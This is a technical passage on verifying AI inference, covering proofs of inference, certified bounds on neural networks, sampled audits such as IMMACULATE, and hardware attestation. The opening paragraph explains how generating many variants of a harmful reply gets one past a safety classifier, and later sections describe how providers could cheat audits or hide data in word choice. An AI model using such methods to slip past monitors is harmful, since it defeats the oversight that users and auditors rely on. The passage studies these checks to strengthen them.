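Liao and colleagues state that their proofs don't show that a reward model is fair, unbiased or hard to fool. The same limit applies to proofs about a safety classifier. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful replies and its misses are independent, a provider who generates 500 versions of a harmful reply has over a 99% chance of getting at least one past it. The provider can then give a valid proof that the classifier scored that version as safe.

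A classifier that is given only the reply also lacks the context. "Yes, you can mix them" is fine if the question was about two kinds of flour, but could be fatal if it was about bleach and ammonia. The classifier should therefore take the prompt as input too, which makes the proof longer. Even then, it would probably miss data hidden in the choice of words. Re-running the model with a fixed seed can limit how much data is hidden this way.

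### Claims about every input in a region

A classifier would be harder to fool if its developer could prove that no small change to a text flips its classification. A trace can't prove this, because it covers only one input.

If the region is a short list, the developer can test every entry. Koomullil does this for embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. Given a fixed list of edits to a text, the certificate compares how far the vector moves under edits that preserve the meaning with how far it moves under edits that change it. A search system needs the edits that change the meaning to move the vector farther. This held for only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. The guarantee covers only the listed edits, so an unlisted rewording could still violate this condition.

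A region with infinitely many inputs needs a mathematical argument that covers all of them at once.

#### A worked example

Take a small network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A trace for $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ shows that $y = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1$ for that input, but not how large $y$ can get across the region.

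The simplest method tracks intervals. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is valid but too high, because $a+b$ reaches 2 only when $b$ is 1, and $a-b$ reaches 2 only when $b$ is −1. The interval method doesn't account for both terms containing the same $b$.

Linear relaxation keeps track of it. Between −2 and 2, the function $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2 + 1$, which meets it at both ends. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

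$$y \le \frac{a+b}{2} + 1 + \frac{a-b}{2} + 1 = a + 2 \le 3$$

The two $b$ terms cancel, and the bound falls to 3. It is still too high because the line lies above ReLU between its endpoints. At $z = 0$, the line equals 1 and ReLU equals 0.

Splitting into cases removes this error. In each case, we know whether $a+b$ and $a-b$ are negative, so we can replace each ReLU with its input or zero, and $y$ becomes a plain sum. The table is a complete certificate that $y$ is at most 2.

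| Case | $y$ equals | Inequalities to add up | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b \ge 0$ and $a-b \ge 0$ | $2a$ | Twice $a \le 1$ | 2 |
| $a+b \ge 0$ and $a-b < 0$ | $a+b$ | $a \le 1$ and $b \le 1$ | 2 |
| $a+b < 0$ and $a-b \ge 0$ | $a-b$ | $a \le 1$ and $-b \le 1$ | 2 |
| $a+b < 0$ and $a-b < 0$ | 0 | None | 0 |

A small program can check this certificate without knowing how anyone found it:

1. It confirms that the cases cover every combination of signs.
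2. In each case, it replaces each ReLU with its input or with zero and compares the result with the second column.
3. It adds up the listed inequalities and confirms that they give the stated bound.
4. It confirms that no bound is above 2.

If a dishonest prover left out the second row, the first step would fail. The bound can't be improved, because the input $a = 1$, $b = 0$ gives exactly 2.

With two ReLUs there are four cases, but with 50 there could be $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion. Verification tools therefore compute a linear bound first and split into cases only where it is too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. In the example, if $y$ only had to stay at or below 3, the linear bound would be enough and the certificate would need no cases. The certificate gets longer as the true maximum gets closer to the limit, and the checker has to go through every case in the certificate.

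One certificate covers every request in the region for as long as the weights stay the same, whereas each reply needs a new proof of inference.

#### How far certified bounds reach

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 of them and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the best tools again used this approach.

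The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, the image classifier from the *Slalom* tests, with 138 million parameters. The problems set for it allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. Transformers are harder to verify because steps such as softmax are more complicated than ReLU. The two transformers in an image-recognition benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The task was to determine whether changing every colour value by at most 1/255 could change the model's classification. The two models classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

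The smallest version of GPT-2 is more than 1,600 times larger than these transformers. The benchmark uses deliberately shrunken models so that tools have a chance within its 100-second limit, and larger ones may be possible with more time. But current language models are millions of times larger than these transformers.

One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, is closer to a filter for a chatbot. It contains two classifiers, each with only about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the vectors of many generated rewordings. The tools had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that box. The proof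 doesn't cover the language model, so a new rewording could produce a vector outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

#### Checking the verifiers

The tools can be wrong. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it and check whether the output breaks the rule. But when a tool reports that no counterexample exists, they usually have nothing to check. If every tool made the same mistake, the organisers would notice only on benchmarks with known answers. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave wrong results or failed to supply a counterexample a total of 62 times. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't try to prove its bounds, accounted for 55 of these.

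The organisers of the 2026 competition have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. They note that research on producing such proofs is growing. The table for the small network is one such proof, and a user who has one needs to trust only the short checking program.

Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the rule on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently, so they published a second ranking that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The argument for the small network also assumes exact arithmetic, so a real GPU could return a value slightly above 2. A certificate for a real system has to include a margin for rounding or apply to an integer model.

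A provider with secret weights can't publish such a certificate, because its formulas contain the weights. But checking a certificate mostly takes additions, multiplications and comparisons, which sumcheck and lookups handle well. In principle, the provider could prove in zero knowledge that the checker accepted a certificate for the committed weights. The work would grow with the number of cases, but the provider would have to do it only once per model and region.

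### BlockCert's empirical certificates

Andric's BlockCert uses the term "certificate" for a record of measurements on models with up to 3 billion parameters. It runs a transformer on sample prompts and records the input and output of each layer, or block. It then builds a copy of each block that runs in a simple program people can inspect, and measures how far the copy's output is from the original's. The certificate lists these errors, the share of tokens with an error below 0.01, and hashes of all the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurements.

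Such copies could help to bound a model's output. If someone proved that the copy always stays within a limit with room to spare, and the original never differed from the copy by more than that margin, the original would stay within the limit too. Andric proved a theorem in Lean for the second part. If $F$ is the original model with $n$ blocks and $\hat F$ is the copy, then

$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1} L_j$$

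where $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error of the copy of block $i$, and $L_j$ is the most that block $j$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. With two blocks, errors of 0.01 in each and a stretch of at most 3 in the second, the total error is at most 0.01 · 3 + 0.01 = 0.04.

The theorem requires both numbers to hold for every input, but Andric measured the errors for TinyLlama, a model with 22 blocks, on sets of four and ten prompts, the larger of which had 251 tokens. Andric also calculated limits on the stretch of between 160,000 and 600,000 for five of the blocks, though part of that calculation holds only in a small region. If the other blocks are similar, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to more than $10^{100}$ by the last under the theorem. The largest error on the test prompts was about 2.

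Andric therefore calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and distinguishes them from formal proofs. The measurements look good: TinyLlama's perplexity on the ten prompts was 253.16 with the original blocks, and the copies matched it to within 0.0001. But in these experiments the copies had the same structure and weights as the originals, so the only differences came from running them in another program. The match was weakest in block 15, where only 91% of tokens were within the tolerance on a prompt full of phrases that might trigger a safety response. A few ordinary prompts could easily miss this weakness.

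Andric also used the method to document a deliberate change to the model. Reducing the output of one part of block 15 to a third made TinyLlama refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and it still answered all 12 harmless ones. The edit changed the block's output by about 4.3 and the model's final vectors by up to 42, so the difference grew about tenfold over the last six blocks. The calculated limit on growth in block 20 alone is 490,000-fold.

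## What verification costs relative to inference

Every check uses the provider's GPUs, the verifier's computer or the connection between them, and most methods reduce the load on one by increasing it on another. The table compares the main systems. An overhead factor of 1 means the check adds as much GPU time as the inference itself takes.

| Method | Overhead factor | Verifier's work | Data per 1,000 tokens | One-time setup | Verifier needs weights? | What it guarantees |
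|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72–94 | 17 s on 24 CPU threads | 18 MB | 39 minutes | No | Exact result, for one token per proof by default |
| Sable | 41–50 | 19 s on one CPU core for 4,096 tokens | 35 MB | Weight commitment | No | Exact result for the whole reply |
| FlashProve-Next (153 checks) | About 103 | 10.8 s on a CPU | 8.4 MB for one short reply | Weight commitment and proof | No | Under half of the computation is wrong |
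| Path test | 5.8 ms per proof | 12 ms | 3.4 MB per proof | Weight commitment | No | Catches some substituted models, but not all forged traces |
| Maverick | About 0 | A laptop checks 7–15 tokens per second | Up to 19 GB before compression | Encoding of the weights | They must be public | Every matrix product is exact |
| TOPLOC | About 0 | One prefill pass on a GPU | 8 KB | Thresholds | Yes | The model processed this text, within rounding |
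| Token-DiFR | 0 | One prefill pass on a GPU | None | Calibration | Yes, and the seed | Statistical evidence from hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| Verde | 2.2–3 | One operator, if there is a dispute | Hashes | Weight commitment | No | Exact result if one prover is honest |
| *IMMACULATE* | Under 0.01, plus 400–900 for each audited request | Checks the audit's result | 1 MB, which the provider keeps | Weight commitment and calibration | No | Catches a provider who cheats on 10% of requests, within weeks |
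| Confidential GPU | 0.01–0.21 | Checks a signature | One signed report per session | Review of the software | No | Approved software ran, if the hardware is secure |

The factor for Verde applies to two providers who both run its slower, reproducible arithmetic on A100 GPUs. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR add almost nothing to the provider's work, but the verifier's pass can take a fifth to half of the GPU time used to generate the reply.

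Maverick shows how much a method can gain by having the client compute part of every layer. Merbaum and colleagues report that a laptop running Qwen3-32B alone takes close to an hour to generate a 128-token reply. With Maverick, the laptop and a desktop with a small GPU generated text 81 to 270 times faster than they could alone. The desktop also reached 24 to 33 tokens per second on Llama 4, while FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token from the same model.

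### How the overhead is measured

A slow baseline makes an overhead factor look small. FlashProve's developers compared their prover with vLLM, an optimized server, running the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, or 94 at the heaviest load tested. The prover handles about 111 tokens per second, so a factor of 72 implies that the server handled around 8,000 per second on each GPU. The factor probably rises under load because a busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently, while the prover gains less.

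Solberg compared Sable's prover with Sable's own engine for the integer model. A factor of 41 to 50 implies that this engine processes about 2,000 tokens per second. Multiplying tokens per second by the parameters each token uses gives about 136 trillion for FlashProve's baseline and 64 trillion for Sable's. Against a baseline as fast as FlashProve's, Sable's factor would be close to 100. This comparison isn't quite fair to Sable either, because the two systems ran on different GPUs and Sable's sequences were four times as long.

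The choice of statement to prove can affect the measured overhead far more than the choice of baseline. Song describes FlashProve's baseline as the time for prefill. Take a request with 524 prompt tokens and 500 reply tokens, and suppose decoding takes five times as much GPU time per token as prefill. If one unit is the GPU time to prefill one token, inference takes 524 + 5·500 = 3,024 units. At 72 units per token, a proof that covers all 1,024 tokens at once takes about 74,000 units, or 24 times as much as inference. With the same prover and GPU but FlashProve's default of one token per proof, the reply takes 500 proofs over an average of about 774 tokens each. That is roughly 28 million units, or about 9,000 times as much as inference.

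Proving speed measured on short contexts is a poor guide to how long it would take to prove an answer about a long document. FlashProve's figures are for at most 1,024 tokens, whereas at 16,384 tokens attention alone accounts for about half of Sable's work.

### Proving a sample of replies

A provider can reduce the overhead by proving only some of its replies. If proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 72/1,000, or 7.2%, to GPU time.

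Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of replies is false and the provider has to prove a random fraction $r$. Each reply is then both false and audited with probability $\alpha r$. If a proof always exposes a false reply, the formula for spot checks gives the chance of catching the provider at least once in $n$ replies:

$$1-(1-\alpha r)^n$$

If 10% of replies are false and one in 1,000 is audited, $\alpha r$ is 0.0001. After 50,000 replies, the chance of detection is about 99.3%. If only 1% of replies are false, reaching the same chance takes ten times as many replies.

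Those 50,000 replies involve only about 50 audits, and 50 would work just as well for a larger service. A provider with a million replies a day could do 50 audits a day by proving one reply in 20,000, which would add 0.36% to its GPU time. A provider with 500 replies a day would have to prove one in ten, which would add 720%.

If only one in 1,000 replies is audited, a false reply has a 99.9% chance of escaping audit, so penalties have to be large to deter cheating. Under the same rule as in TAO, a provider that saves 0.8 cents on each false reply must lose more than $8 each time an audit catches one.

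As with spot checks within a trace, the provider must commit to each reply, along with the request and the random seed, before anyone chooses which replies to audit. A missing proof must count as a failed audit. Otherwise, the provider could claim to have lost the file whenever a false reply was chosen.

The formula also needs adjusting if an audit can miss a false reply. If each audit checks one token, and a cheaper model would produce the same token 80% of the time, audits catch only a fifth of the false replies they check. The verifier then needs about five times as many audits.

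### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* is a tested version of this idea for closed models that run in ordinary floating point. The auditor poses as a normal user. When the auditor demands an audit, the provider must run the full-precision model on the same request and compare the resulting scores with those it committed to when it replied.

The reference run uses the same tokens and experts as the original run. At each step, the audit measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two runs' token probabilities. If the original run gave two tokens 73% and 27% and the reference run gives them 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.03. A reply fails if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold at too many steps.

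The experiments used questions about maths, trivia and general facts. They compared honest 16-bit runs with 8-bit copies and, for two of the four models, with a smaller model from the same family. The first three columns of figures show how often the distance exceeded 0.1. The last two show the share of dishonest replies that failed the audit. That share varied with the type of question.

| Model | Honest run | 8-bit copy | Smaller model | 8-bit replies caught | Smaller-model replies caught |
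|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | Not tested | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested |

The audit misses most 8-bit replies because its limits are lenient, which keeps false alarms very rare. Many audits can still expose the provider. The paper proposes about 3,000 a day and allows up to three daily failures. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit catches 1% of the false replies, the auditor should see about three failures a day. More than three will occur on about 35% of days, so the provider has about a two in a million chance of getting through a month undetected. Catching a smaller model takes far fewer audits. With the same 10% cheating, even the lowest detection rate in the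 table, 42%, gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in about 70 audits.

An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million, according to the paper. This depends on a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, which the team estimated by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. None of the few thousand honest replies they tested failed, but zero failures in 3,000 replies is also consistent with a rate of up to about one in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would fail on about a third of days. The auditor would need to test many more honest runs before punishing a provider for failing the check.

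#### What the audits cost

Recording the scores reduced the server's throughput by 0.3–1%. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. The paper treats the audit time as negligible because fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. At 3,000 audits a day, that rate requires more than 300 million daily requests. A service with one million daily requests and the same number of audits would need 1.2 to 2.7 hours of audit time for every hour its GPUs spend serving customers.

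The audits are slow because the prototype re-runs the model in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Although the paper presents its method as working without trusted hardware, the tested version requires trusting Intel, which makes the processor. A cryptographic proof would remove that requirement. FlashProve's factor of 72 is lower than the prototype's 400 to 900, but FlashProve proves an integer model, so it can't simply replace the full-precision reference run.

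#### What the audits can miss

A dishonest provider could try to invent scores that look closer to the reference. The paper argues that this is pointless for a provider that only wants to save money, because if it could produce better scores with little computation, it could use them to write better replies. The argument doesn't apply to a provider that wants to change particular answers and is willing to pay for the extra computation. The paper excludes such attacks, and its guarantee assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

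The method should also catch providers who bill for reasoning tokens the model never produced, since the recorded scores have to account for every billed token. The paper supports this with a mathematical argument but no experiment.

### Hardware attestation

A provider can also run the whole model on a confidential-computing GPU, which protects data from the machine's operator and helps prove what software is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs:

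1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. It signs this hash with a key that the client can trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
3. The client checks both signatures and compares the hash with that of software it trusts.
4. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed.

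The signature identifies the software but doesn't cover any particular reply. To link the two, the software has to check the weights against a published commitment and sign every reply with a key that never leaves the isolated machine. Somebody also has to review the software, because the attestation will still be valid if the software lets the operator load other weights.

#### Measured slowdown

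In early tests on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, confidential computing slowed inference slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most requests, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput on H100s fell by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on a rented cloud machine. The ordinary server handled 11.5–21% more work than the confidential one, and at a fixed rate of requests, users of the confidential server waited 22–28% longer for the first token.

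Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed the newer B200 by 1–3% with a well-configured server but by 30–40% with some standard configurations, which helps explain why the results vary so much. The GPU's calculations take about as long as without it. The extra time goes into encrypting data and commands sent to and between GPUs, and each command to start a GPU program takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with 181 such commands per token-generation step, confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the server bundled all the commands into one, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

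Even without bundling, the extra time in this test was about 1.4 times the ordinary time, or a fiftieth of FlashProve's overhead. The provider can also keep its usual number formats and random sampling.

#### Trust in the manufacturer

In return, clients have to trust the hardware. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware (the software built into the chip) and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Nvidia restricts precise timers in confidential mode because of side channels. Merbaum and colleagues caution that the security guarantees may not always hold in practice.

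The speed tests don't show whether the hardware is secure. Asad and Grunseid assume it is, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot (a check on the software that starts the machine) turned off.

Verification is a demanding use for this hardware because the provider being checked may own it. A hospital that rents a confidential GPU mainly worries about a curious employee or another customer. A client who suspects the provider has to assume an attacker with unlimited time and physical access to the chips. If that attacker extracted a signing key, it could certify false replies, and clients couldn't tell them from genuine ones until the manufacturer revoked the key. A mathematical proof avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on any secret inside the provider's machine.

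Song and the *IMMACULATE* paper both object that attestation ties providers to particular Nvidia GPUs and leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a Google system from November 2025 that runs models on TPUs and gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation against Google's "internal reference values". This check can protect Google from a compromised machine, but a client who doubts Google would need published values and a way to verify them independently.
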